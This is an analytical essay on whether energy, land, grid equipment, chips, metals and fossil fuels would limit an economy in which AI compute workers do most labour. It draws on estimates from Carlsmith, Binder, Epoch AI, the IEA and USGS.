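The figure of one PFLOP/s comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the computing power required. The method Carlsmith trusts most estimates how much computing it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. Plausible estimates range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that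 10<sup>15</sup>, or one PFLOP/s, is enough.

On Binder's server, that range corresponds to about 1 to 9,000 watts per office worker. Carlsmith thinks the probability that the true requirement is above 10<sup>21</sup> is below 10 percent. If it were, a compute worker would need more than 90 megawatts, and nobody would build one with today's chips.

Software that doesn't imitate the brain might need much less computing than any of these figures. Binder's calculation is generous in another respect, because it assumes that the chips always run at their rated speed. In practice they spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that chips serving AI models achieve only 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed, which would turn 91 watts into somewhere between 300 and 1,800. (Slightly less in reality, since a waiting chip draws less power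 than a busy one.)

### What the meters show

Another approach is to measure the energy AI systems use to do people's work, without reference to the brain. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, gave the language model GLM 5.2 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. The model used 0.43 megajoules per task and saved an expert 1.64 hours on average. Spread over the time saved, that energy averages 73 watts, less than a fifth of Binder's 400.

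The energy figure includes failed attempts but not cooling, which would add perhaps a tenth. The grading is less reliable, because another AI model judged whether each result was at least as good as the expert's, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 comparisons they checked. When Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with experts who were using AI themselves, the time saved per joule fell by 65 percent, which is equivalent to about 210 watts.

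An agent with a server to itself wastes much more energy. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran coding tasks one at a time on a server with two chips, and the server drew 1,406 watts on average. The chips drew about 800 watts while the model generated text and about 150 while the agent ran tests or searched files, but the rest of the server stayed on throughout. The server used 63 times as much energy for each piece of text as when it answered many users at once.

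Epoch AI instead started from the amount of text that OpenAI's models process in a day. It compared this with the amount a person gets through in eight hours of thinking, and with the amount that GPT-5, one of those models, uses to do programming work that would take a person eight hours. From these comparisons, it estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware in 2025 for about 7 million digital workers, counting only tasks that AI could already do. The estimate ranges from 400,000 to 300 million workers. If the hardware draws as much power as Binder's server, 7 million workers would each use about 310 watts during working hours.

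The highest central estimate is about 5,000 terawatt-hours a year for the work of a billion people. It comes from *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a 2026 essay that infers electricity use from what companies pay for AI output and the share of that price that goes to electricity. An earlier version, written before a reader pointed to figures from real analyst work, assumed more than ten times as much AI output per workday.

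| Estimate | Power while working | Average over a year with 2,000 working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Zeinali and colleagues, against unaided experts | 73 watts | 17 watts |
| Zeinali and colleagues, against experts using AI | 210 watts | 48 watts |
| Epoch AI | 310 watts | 70 watts |
| Binder | 400 watts | 91 watts |
| Luo and colleagues, one agent per server | 1,400 watts | 320 watts |
| *AI energy forecasts* essay | 2,500 watts | 570 watts |

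The row for Luo and colleagues assumes that the agent works at human speed. All the rows except Binder's cover work that AI can do now. That work may be the easy part, so other jobs could take more power.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, lists 2,150 watt-hours for a day of heavy use of coding agents, which averages 90 watts over 24 hours. The apparent match with Binder's estimate doesn't really confirm it, because *TokWatt*'s figure is the midpoint of two people's logs. Simon Couch estimated 1,300 watt-hours a day, and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated 3,000 in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Both were working alongside their agents, so nobody knows how many workers' output the agents added.

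### How many workers the world's electricity could run

The world used 31,779 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), an average of 3.6 trillion watts. That would run about 40 billion compute workers at 91 watts each, 11 times the human workforce of roughly 3.6 billion. It would run 6.4 billion at 570 watts each, or 400 million at 9,000 watts, the high end of Carlsmith's range.

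The Climate Brink cites a trend in which the computing chips do per joule doubles about every two years. If that trend continued and the number of compute workers doubled every year, their total power use would still grow by about 41 percent a year.

These totals cover only the workers, not the machines they would operate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts humanity's use of all forms of energy at about 20 trillion watts, or 5,600 watts for each person who works. The 91 watts for a compute worker are less than 2% of that. Some of the 5,600 watts heats homes and fuels family cars, which compute workers don't need. Most of the rest goes to furnaces, trucks, chemical plants and the like, and an economy that doubled its workforce would need more of those too.

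### From watts to square meters

In a survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the typical large American solar farm with panels that follow the sun produced 394 megawatt-hours per acre per year, or 11 watts per square meter averaged over the whole year, including nights. British solar farms produce about half as much from the same area.

At the American yield, the office compute worker needs about 8 square meters of solar farm, and a compute worker with a robot needs 31. The table shows how much land compute workers would need to match the human workforce.

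| Power per worker | Solar farm per worker | Solar farm for 3.6 billion workers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 watts | 1.5 m² | 5,500 km² |
| 91 watts | 8 m² | 30,000 km² |
| 340 watts (with a robot) | 31 m² | 110,000 km² |
| 570 watts | 51 m² | 185,000 km² |
| 9,000 watts | 820 m² | 3 million km² |

Thirty thousand square kilometers is about the size of Belgium, or 2 percent of the area of the world's cities and other built-up land. Crops cover about 16 million square kilometers. Only the case in the bottom row would be a serious problem, since it would take twice the area of all the world's cities.

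The data centers themselves need very little land. The developers of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, planned roughly 1.2 gigawatts of capacity on about 4 square kilometers. That is 300 watts per square meter, so each compute worker would take up about a third of a square meter.

The machines again need far more land than the compute. If electric equipment halved the 5,600 watts per worker and solar farms supplied the rest, each worker would need about 250 square meters. An economy with a hundred times today's workforce and the same equipment per worker would need 90 million square kilometers, which is nearly all the habitable land on Earth. Building in deserts, nuclear power and better machines would relax that limit, but land could become scarce after a hundredfold expansion even though compute workers use so little of it.

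### Why land held back farming economies

Before coal, nearly all the energy that people used came from plants, as food for workers, fodder for oxen and wood for fires. Over a year, crops store less than 1 percent of the sunlight that falls on them, whereas a solar panel converts about 20 percent into electricity.

A medieval farmer might harvest a ton of wheat from a hectare, or about 3.4 million kilocalories. A person eating 2,500 kilocalories a day needs 2,700 square meters of that field. Keeping a quarter of the harvest as seed and leaving a third of the land fallow doubles the area to 5,400 square meters, not counting pasture or woodland. This is about 650 times the land a compute worker needs.

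When the population grew, families divided the same fields among more workers or plowed worse land, so each worker produced less. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that this continued until people were too poor for the population to grow. Better farming then mostly led to more people, with little lasting gain in living standards.

Something similar could happen to compute workers if good sites ran short. Farming populations rarely grew by even 1 percent a year, so the process took centuries. The number of compute workers could double every year, and at that rate an advantage of 650 to 1 would last a little over nine years.

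That is still a lot of room, and solar panels can go on dry, stony ground that wouldn't suit wheat. Power lines can then carry the output to where it is needed. The energy needs of heavy industry are therefore more likely to bring back the farming limit than those of the compute workers.

### Location and permission

An acre of American farmland costs a little over $4,000 on average, or about $1 per square meter. The land for one compute worker's solar power would cost about $9. By Binder's figures, the worker's share of the server and its building costs about $3,300. If farmland became a hundred times more expensive, the solar site would still cost less than a third as much as that share.

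In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, developers have paid more than $2 million an acre, about 500 times the price of average farmland. They pay the premium for fiber-optic cables, nearby customers, access to the grid (where waits are a separate problem) and zoning that allows them to build, not because area is scarce. Even at that price, a third of a square meter costs only about $150.

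So money is rarely the obstacle. The *AI energy forecasts* essay notes that electricity can be a small part of the cost and still delay construction, because sites, permits and connections take time however much a company is willing to pay. A high price doesn't automatically increase the supply of permitted land the way it might increase the supply of copper, because a company can't legally buy a town council's vote.

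People who live near data centers have some reason to object to them. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes how xAI installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power a data center in Memphis. Nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighborhoods. The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. Between 2020 and 2025, prices in states with many data centers often rose less than the national average. But in early 2026, wholesale prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers.

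Some local governments have refused data centers outright. In August 2025, the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new ones for a year. That month, Tucson's council unanimously rejected a large project after residents objected to its demand for water and power. The developer then pursued the same site under the county's authority, with a cooling system that uses much less water. By March 2025, opponents had blocked $18 billion worth of American projects and delayed $46 billion worth, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition.

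Singapore stopped approving data centers in 2019 and began to allow a few again in 2022. Meanwhile, developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. Computing can move because its product travels by cable, so one region that allows data centers can serve customers in many that don't. A local ban therefore raises costs and causes delays, but only a very widespread ban would limit total computing capacity.

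Solar farms may face more local opposition than the data centers they power, because they need about 25 times as much land and so have many more neighbors. Ohio has let its counties ban large solar farms since 2021. But if a compute worker replaces an employee who costs $70,000 a year, each square meter of its solar farm supports more than $8,000 of work a year, and developers could make large payments to rural counties with even a small share of that. Towns that turn down today's tax revenue might accept such payments, but fast growth would also require thousands of towns to decide at once.

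## Shortages that delay growth without capping it

AI companies have run short of one input after another since 2023, but investment can expand the supply of each. In 2023 they were short of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a single AI chip. In 2024 and 2025 they were short mostly of electric power, and in 2026 mostly of the chips themselves, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security.

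Chip packaging is an example of a slow input. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the main supplier, could package about 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 two years later, according to industry estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Capacity doubled about every eleven months, but the four largest designers of AI chips still used more than 90 percent of it in 2025 because demand had also grown.

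### Electricity for data centers

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). Electricity use by data centers built for AI rose by 50 percent. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centers, and the IEA expects them to invest 75 percent more in 2026.

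Despite this spending, the IEA doesn't expect data centres' electricity use to grow any faster. It projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, and its November outlook puts the figure at about 1,000, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Either figure means growth of about 15 percent a year. The IEA says shortages have made faster growth less likely in the next few years, but it thinks demand could exceed its projections after 2030, once new factories have relieved the shortages.

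### Waiting for the grid

Connecting a large new power source to the American grid takes more than five years, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Patel and Dean, 2025). Much of the delay comes from planning, permits and a long queue of applications, some for projects that developers will never finish. An earlier IEA analysis found that grid constraints could delay around 20 percent of the data-center capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

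Developers can't do much about this by offering more money, but different rules could help. Patel and Dean cite a Duke University study that found existing lines could serve another 76 gigawatts if data centers agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year. All the world's data centers together drew an average of only 55 gigawatts in 2025.

Developers can also avoid the queue by paying for gas turbines next to the data center. The IEA calculates that, for a reliable supply, these sites need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than they use. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but are building only 5.6 gigawatts, according to the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*. New turbines take about five years to arrive, so this isn't necessarily faster than waiting in the queue.

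### Paying double for a turbine

Turbine orders rose by 70 percent in 2025, but manufacturers have been slow to expand. A new factory needs 10 to 30 years of demand to pay for itself at their usual profit margins. In the early 2000s they expanded for a boom in electricity demand that never came, and the unused capacity almost bankrupted them.

Buyers could make expansion more attractive by paying more. Patel and Dean estimate that power generation is only about 7 percent of a data center's cost, so paying double for generation to get it faster would add about $700 million to the cost of a $10 billion data center.

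Chips account for about $6.5 billion of the original cost and lose their value over roughly three years, so each idle month wastes about $180 million. If the developer already has the chips, the extra payment is worthwhile as long as the power arrives at least four months sooner.

This works for one developer, but if every developer pays double, the factories still produce the same number of turbines this year, and the higher price only affects who gets them. Supply increases once the manufacturers spend the extra money on new capacity. The three largest expect to sell about 100 gigawatts of turbines for $100 billion over five years, and together they invest about $5 billion a year. Doubling the price would bring in another $100 billion, enough for 20 years of investment at that rate, so higher spending could shorten the wait considerably, but only after a few years.

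Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, take two to three years to arrive for much the same reason. Their makers are adding some capacity at existing factories but planning few new ones. Higher prices or guaranteed orders could lead them to build more, but some of the electrical equipment data centers need also depends on materials from a few suppliers, notably in China.

Patel and Dean think skilled labor might become the most acute shortage. The 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene has more than 5,000 workers. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 417,000 workers, compared with 800,000 electricians in the United States. Compute workers with robot bodies could eventually relieve this shortage, but they couldn't do much about slow permitting.

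### The memory shortage of 2026

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks ordinary memory chips to move data faster. A gigabyte of it takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. When manufacturers switch to making it, they can make much less memory for phones and laptops.

According to CNAS, some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, and prices for flash storage rose by more than 300 percent. In May 2026, analysts expected the PC market to shrink by 11 percent that year and the smartphone market by 13 percent.

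The delay arises partly because a chip factory takes two to four years to build and partly because manufacturers are cautious about investing. Memory makers were losing money in 2023 and cut investment that year and the next, just as demand from AI companies took off. Earlier gluts had already reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three. The IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027, and the head of SK Hynix, one of the three, has said it could continue until 2030.

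In the meantime, a buyer who bids more gets memory that someone else would have bought. Some capacity isn't available at any price, because manufacturers have committed it under long-term contracts. But high prices have also led them to invest more in 2026. If they build too much, prices will crash again. A glut like that is a useful sign that an input is slow to expand but not fixed, because a fixed input such as land can't be overproduced.

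### Ordering for a much bigger economy

If the economy doubled every year, buyers facing waits this long would have to order enough for a far larger economy than the one that existed when they ordered.

| Input | Wait | Economy grows meanwhile, at 3% a year | Economy grows meanwhile, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | by 3–6% | to 2–4 times its size |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | by 6–9% | to 4–8 times |
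| Chip factory | 2–4 years | by 6–13% | to 4–16 times |
| Gas turbines | 5 years | by 16% | to 32 times |
| Grid connection for a large power source | over 5 years | by over 16% | to over 32 times |

A turbine maker that isn't sure about demand in 2030 would be unlikely to build factories to meet 32 times the demand. In practice, growth would be slower than this until people found ways to shorten the waits or do without the inputs that take longest to get.

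Waits can also get longer as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how AI developers once only had to rent a few chips, then had to buy tens of thousands, and now need new data centers and chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait.

### Would chips hold back an automated economy?

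Binder doubts that chips would be the main limit once compute supplies all the labor. In *The AI industrial explosion*, the power industry takes the longest to double of the sectors critical for growth. Posting as djbinder in reply to a reader, Binder argued that chip production is only a small part of the physical capital needed, and that an industry with long lead times can compensate by producing more. Even if robots and compute cost ten times as much as expected, the economy in Binder's model doubles in just over two years.

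One reader objected that chip production is very complex and has long lead times, so even a massive increase in spending might not expand it fast enough. Chip production might become the limit only after several doublings, and the reader still thought growth would probably be quite fast.

Binder's point about the small share of capital is weaker than it seems. In 2021, carmakers had unfinished cars worth tens of thousands of dollars each sitting on their lots because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. The shortage cost the industry an estimated $210 billion. Carmakers could easily have paid more for the chips, but they still had to wait for them.

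If every chip factory takes three years to build, an industry growing by 14 percent a year needs new factories under construction equal to about half its existing capacity. To double every year, it needs seven times its existing capacity under construction. That is a huge commitment, but the three-year wait doesn't make it impossible. Money may not be the main obstacle either, since Patel and Dean calculate that Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could have paid for everything TSMC invested over the previous three years.

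An engineer who works on AI at a Samsung chip factory is much more pessimistic. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity only from 14 percent a year to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent over the next two to three years, even with capable humanoid robots. The engineer's reasons are mostly physical:

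- A wafer can take months to go through thousands of processing steps, and engineers must run real wafers to find out what causes defects. Getting a new process to work well has historically taken one to two years.
- Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Assembling one and setting it up in a factory takes seven to nine months.
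- Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and some equipment faults appear only after weeks or months of testing.

The engineer calls the 20 to 30 percent speedup "ultimately a guess". Most of the physical delays postpone a factory's start without limiting how many factories people can build at the same time. A thousand concrete floors can cure in the same month as one. The estimate also covers only two or three years, about as long as it takes to build one factory, while Binder's model runs through several doublings.

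Specialists also disagree about whether a shortage of workers holds back chip production. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that a shortage of skilled people limits how far chip capacity can grow by 2034, although they think a significant expansion is plausible. Compute workers could relieve that shortage. The Samsung engineer thinks technicians are fairly quick to train and machines already do nearly everything in advanced factories except maintenance and repairs, so automating the rest would help very little.

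*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* notes that chipmakers have used better chips to make better chips for decades, and that their industry has outgrown the world economy without growing explosively. But people still had to design the equipment and build the factories, so this history doesn't show what would happen if they no longer had to.

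### Evidence that would decide it

ASML's output may be the most useful number to watch. The Samsung engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML roughly triple its yearly production of EUV machines within two years, despite its reliance on specialized suppliers. ASML plans to expand its capacity by about 30 percent in 2027, according to the newsletter *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*. That is faster than chip capacity is growing now but far too slow for an economy that doubles every year. ASML made this plan for a world in which people still do most of the work, so a faster increase would be strong evidence for Binder's view, stronger than a slow one would be against it.

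Another test is whether AI can shorten the one to two years that engineers spend getting a new process to work. The engineer's main argument would be much weaker if simulations could predict defects without months of trial production. But if new factories still needed as many trial runs after AI had taken over the analysis, Binder's model would need a longer delay for chips than for other goods.

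A more detailed model could resolve some of the disagreement without waiting for better AI. Binder's model of the transition divides the American economy into 71 sectors, and Binder acknowledges that one of them could hide a chip shortage. A more detailed version could treat advanced chips, EUV machines and their optics as separate industries, each with its own construction time. If chip production still expanded faster than power supply, the case for a chip limit would be much weaker.

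The result also depends on how much computing a worker needs. Binder concedes that compute costs a thousand times higher than assumed could slow growth considerably, though probably not for long. A compute worker's share of a server and its building would then cost about $3.3 million at Binder's prices, instead of $3,300, and chips would no longer be a small part of the capital.

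## Minerals and fossil fuels

Metals and fossil fuels are exhaustible stocks, so their cost depends on how much people have already extracted, and an economy that doubles every year extracts a great deal in a short time. Mining companies dig the best ore first, which leaves poorer rock for each new mine. As a result, they can't always end a shortage by opening more mines, the way chipmakers can by building more factories.

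### Why poorer ore costs more

The grade of an ore is the percentage of metal in the rock. Copper ore mined today averages roughly 0.5 percent, so a company has to dig up and crush about 200 metric tons of rock for each ton of copper, even if it recovers all the metal. In 1900 the average was about 2 percent, so about 50 tons of rock were enough.

After grinding the rock, the company separates out a concentrate that is about 30 percent copper and sends it to a smelter. Smelting costs the same whatever the ore's grade, because the concentrate is the same, but digging and grinding cost more as the grade falls. *The AI industrial explosion* uses the simple rule that halving the grade doubles the rock, trucks, mills and energy needed for the same amount of copper.

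Binder cites two studies whose results differ from this rule. Fizaine and Court compared 34 metals and found that halving the grade raises energy use by only about 50 percent, less than the rule gives, partly because their figure includes smelting. Koppelaar and Koppelaar looked only at mining and milling and found a somewhat steeper rise than the rule gives, because companies have to grind poor ores more finely to free the grains of metal-bearing mineral.

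### Copper for a bigger economy

Binder assumes that nearly all the copper people have ever mined, about 800 million tons, is still in use in buildings, cables and machines. An economy that doubled its capital stock and built things the same way would need as much copper again. Recycling would hardly help if the stock doubled every year, because ten-year-old equipment would contain only a thousandth of the copper in use.

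| Capital stock | Copper mined in total | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Rock per ton of copper | Mining equipment per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 800 million tons | 0.5% | 200 tons | 1× |
| 2 times | 1,600 million tons | 0.37% | 270 tons | 1.4× |
| 5 times | 4,000 million tons | 0.25% | 400 tons | 2× |
| 10 times | over 5,000 million tons | 0.15% | 670 tons | 3.3× |

The row for a doubled stock is fairly reliable. Doubling the stock would take another 800 million tons of copper. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), from the US Geological Survey (USGS), puts reserves, meaning copper that mining companies could extract profitably now, at 980 million tons.

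The other rows are more speculative. The best study of copper grades that Binder cites covers only 1.778 billion tons of mineable copper, so the grades for larger expansions are extrapolations. Flanagan reports that, as of 2015, 1.5 billion tons remained in identified deposits and another 3.5 billion in undiscovered deposits that geologists expect to exist. A fivefold stock would require 3.2 billion tons beyond what people have already mined, and over half of that would have to come from undiscovered deposits. In strict proportion, a tenfold stock would require 7.2 billion tons more, which exceeds the 5 billion tons in identified and undiscovered deposits combined. Without substitution, copper would run out at about a sevenfold expansion.

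Estimates like these have been much too low before. In 1970, geologists put the world's copper resources, including undiscovered ones, at 1.6 billion tons, of which about 280 million were reserves. Companies have since mined 712 million tons, yet reserves are now 3.5 times what they were in 1970, according to USGS (2026). The agency compares reserves to a working inventory, because companies don't pay to explore deposits they won't need for decades.

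But ore grades can fall even as the inventory grows. In Chile's copper mines, the average grade fell by 25 percent between 2003 and 2013 and energy use rose by 46 percent, though some of that increase may reflect higher output. Copper still became cheaper relative to wages for most of the time that grades were falling to a quarter of their 1900 level, so better mining methods and rising wages more than made up for the extra rock that had to be processed.

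### The mineralogical barrier

In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that copper occurs in two forms. Some of it is in grains of copper minerals, in ores with at least about 0.1 percent copper. The rest is single atoms scattered through the crystals of ordinary rock, at far lower concentrations. Skinner thought very little copper occurred at concentrations between the two.

A company can crush an ore and float off the copper-bearing grains. It can't separate copper atoms scattered through rock this way, so it would have to break down the whole rock chemically, using an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The same problem applies to nickel, cobalt, zinc, tin, lead, gold, silver and the platinum metals. Trammell and Korinek are right that anyone with enough energy could refine thinly spread metals, but refining these would take an enormous amount.

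It is hard to establish whether the barrier exists, because mining companies have little reason to sample rock with 0.05 percent copper, and measurements are therefore scarce in the range that would settle the question. On the rival view, the distribution has a single peak, and the amount of copper keeps rising as the grade falls to that of ordinary rock. If that view is right, rock with 0.05 percent copper would need about ten times as much equipment per ton of copper as today's ore. That would be expensive, but much less expensive than Skinner's argument implies.

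The tenfold row in the table is doubtful on either view. Binder puts the practical minimum for today's milling methods at about 0.2 percent, above the 0.15 percent in that row, and concedes that the smooth trend probably breaks down there.

The dispute is less serious because other materials can replace copper in many uses. Aluminum conducts 61 percent as well as copper for the same thickness and has a third of the density, so an aluminum cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section but weighs about half as much. Most overhead power lines already use it. Aluminum motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones, which is awkward in a robot's arm but acceptable in most factories. Flanagan also lists plastic as a substitute in water pipes, optical fiber in telephone lines, and titanium and steel in heat exchangers.

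Smelting a ton of aluminum takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. Replacing the 23 million tons of copper mined each year would take about 12 million tons of aluminum and 180 terawatt-hours, just over half a percent of the world's electricity. If copper became expensive enough, most electrical uses would switch to aluminum, which limits how much a copper shortage could slow growth.

### Abundant metals and scarce ones

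The next table gives Binder's estimates of how much more equipment mines would need per ton of metal, assuming no improvement in technology and no seabed mining.

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times | A way to do without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× | rarely needed |
| Aluminum | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× | rarely needed |
| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× | aluminum, in thicker cables |
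| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× | low-nickel steels, titanium alloys |
| Dysprosium | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× | weaker magnets, or motors without rare earths |
| Iridium | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× | alkaline electrolyzers |

The best iron ores in use are only about twice as rich as the worst, so the cost of iron can't rise much as miners move from one to the other. *Iron Ore* (Tuck, 2026) puts world resources at more than 260 billion tons of iron, and miners extract 1.6 billion a year. That is enough for over 160 years at today's rate, but only a little over seven if output doubled every year. Miners would then have to turn to poorer rock, but they would face no sudden jump in difficulty, because iron is common throughout the crust. Binder calls iron geologically unconstrained at any plausible scale, which is fair for a tenfold expansion but too strong for a hundredfold one.

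Aluminum makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust. The world has 55 to 75 billion tons of bauxite, its usual ore, and produces 440 million tons a year. *Bauxite and Alumina* (Merrill, 2026) reports that most of the big producing countries also have "essentially inexhaustible" supplies in poorer materials such as clay. Electricity is a tighter limit. Smelters made 74 million tons of aluminum in 2025 (USGS, *Aluminum*, 2026). At 15 megawatt-hours a ton, smelting already uses about 3.5 percent of the world's electricity.

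Nickel is harder to scale up because so little of it is in rich deposits. A study that Binder cites found only 1.7 percent of nickel resources in the highest-grade band, compared with 15 to 20 percent for iron or zinc. *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026) puts world resources at more than 350 million tons, with at most a tenth on the seabed, but also cites a 2022 estimate of 4.5 billion tons for seabed deposits alone. Some of the seabed nickel is in loose lumps that a vehicle could vacuum up from depths of four to six kilometers. Nobody was mining these lumps commercially as of 2025, mainly because the International Seabed Authority had not finished its rules.

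Dysprosium, a rare earth, lets strong magnets keep working when a motor gets hot. It makes up only 2 to 4 percent of the magnet, but it occurs mixed with other rare earths in proportions set by the deposit. To get enough, a fast-growing economy might have to mine 50 to 100 times as much of the whole mixture and throw most of it away. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths but have about a tenth of the energy product, which measures how strong a magnet is for its size. Motors that use them would be heavier, which is a drawback for humanoid robots because they have to carry their own motors.

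Iridium is even rarer. Mines produced about 7 tons in 2025, more than 80 percent of it in South Africa, according to the *Iridium Factsheet* (2026) from IPA, the platinum industry's trade body. One type of electrolyzer, a machine that uses electricity to split water and make hydrogen, needs about 400 kilograms per gigawatt. If all the iridium mined went into these electrolyzers, a year's output would be enough for 17.5 gigawatts, and a thousand gigawatts would take 57 years. Alkaline electrolyzers do the same job without iridium. The price of iridium fell by 9 percent in 2025, which USGS's *Platinum Group* (2026) attributes partly to investors' waning enthusiasm for hydrogen.

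A shortage of any of these metals can stop production of a particular product, but it would cap the whole economy only if no design could avoid the metal. Designers can already avoid copper, nickel, dysprosium and iridium in most of their uses. An economy that had to use all the substitutes at once would need more equipment for the same output, but penalties such as motors 30 percent larger would slow growth only moderately.

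### Why metals barely slow Binder's economy

Binder's economy grows at a continuously compounded rate of 78.8 percent a year if mines and wells need no more equipment per ton than they do now and everyone reinvests all output. The table shows the growth rate if one group of mines or wells needs more.

| Group that needs more equipment | 2 times as much | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
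| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 78.6% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 77.9% | 75.2% | 71.2% | 64.3% |
| Oil and gas | 73.0% | 58.2% | 41.0% | 23.3% |

Mining accounts for only about 4 percent of the supply chain for new capital goods, so even a large rise in its cost makes machines only slightly more expensive. Binder attributes a loss of about two percentage points a year to costlier metals, assuming two to three times as much equipment for the copper group and about 1.5 times as much for other ores. Adding up the separate rows gives a loss nearer to one point. The model also excludes switching from copper to aluminum, which makes the estimate more pessimistic still.

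However, those multipliers cover an economy up to about ten times today's size, which this one would reach in roughly three years. The result is good evidence that metals wouldn't slow the first few doublings much, but it doesn't extend to a hundredfold expansion, and land-based copper would run short long before that point.

### Mines, quotas and export controls

The calculation also assumes that mining can keep up. Today's mines add about 3 percent a year to the copper in use. To double it in one year, they would have to produce 800 million tons, 35 times their present output.

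New mines take 10 to 20 years to develop, while data centers take one to three, the mining executive Jonathan Price told a World Economic Forum panel, according to Digital Watch's *Geopolitics of Materials*. Binder's main estimate assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and other structures. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the model counts the time that money is tied up, and most of a mine's wait goes to exploration, studies and permits, before the expensive construction starts. Still, the mine produces no ore during those years. AI geologists could interpret surveys faster and robots could drill at many sites at once, so the wait would probably shrink, though permits might still take years.

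Lithium is an encouraging precedent. World output rose from about 6,100 tons in 1994 (excluding the United States) to 290,000 tons in 2025, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). That is about 13 percent a year, and growth in 2025 alone was 31 percent. But lithium started from a tiny base, and copper miners would have to open far more pits to grow at the same rate.

Governments can also cut supply much faster than companies can replace it. China makes about 94 percent of rare-earth magnets and banned the export of its processing technology in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. In April 2025 it put export controls on dysprosium and six other elements. It added five more in October, then suspended those additions in November for a year, according to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026). The April controls were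 still in force in December 2025, though China had begun giving some exporters general licenses.

The average price of dysprosium oxide was $239 a kilogram in 2025, down from $410 in 2021, according to *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026). So the metal wasn't becoming geologically scarcer. Yet experts told S&P Global that the small export trade in materials containing dysprosium had stopped. The US government has responded with loans for new supplies, including $465 million for a mine in Brazil.

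Indonesia, which mines two thirds of the world's nickel, limits how much ore each company may dig. Its 2026 quotas amount to an 11 percent cut in mine supply, according to Goldman Sachs' *How Indonesia Drove a Rally in Nickel*, although the government often grants increases later in the year. The nickel market had been in surplus since 2022. Such measures can raise prices suddenly, but a government can lift them as quickly, so they are more like the local bans on data centers than like depletion.

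### Oil, gas and coal

Fuel can't be recycled, so Binder asks how much of it people used to build today's capital stock and how many more times they could build that stock.

The oil estimate starts from the share of world output that goes into investment, about 25 percent. The industries that make capital goods use 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the average, which would put their share of the oil at 38 to 50 percent. Binder settles on a third, presumably because some of what they built has since worn out. That is about 500 billion of the 1,572 billion barrels people have extracted.

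| Fuel | Extracted so far | Still recoverable | Used to build today's capital | Expansion it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 1,572 billion barrels | 1,500 billion | 500 billion | about 2 times |
| Natural gas | 150 trillion m³ | 790 trillion | 38 trillion | 8 to 10 times |
| Coal | 400 billion tons | over 9,600 billion | 130 billion | well over 10 times |

Doubling the capital stock would take another 500 billion barrels of oil, plus 200 to 500 billion for transport, chemicals and heating in the meantime. That is possible, but it would leave only 20 to 30 percent of the original oil in the ground, most of it expensive to extract. Oil from wells on land in the Middle East breaks even at $27 a barrel, compared with $65 for Canadian-style oil sands and $90 for the Arctic.

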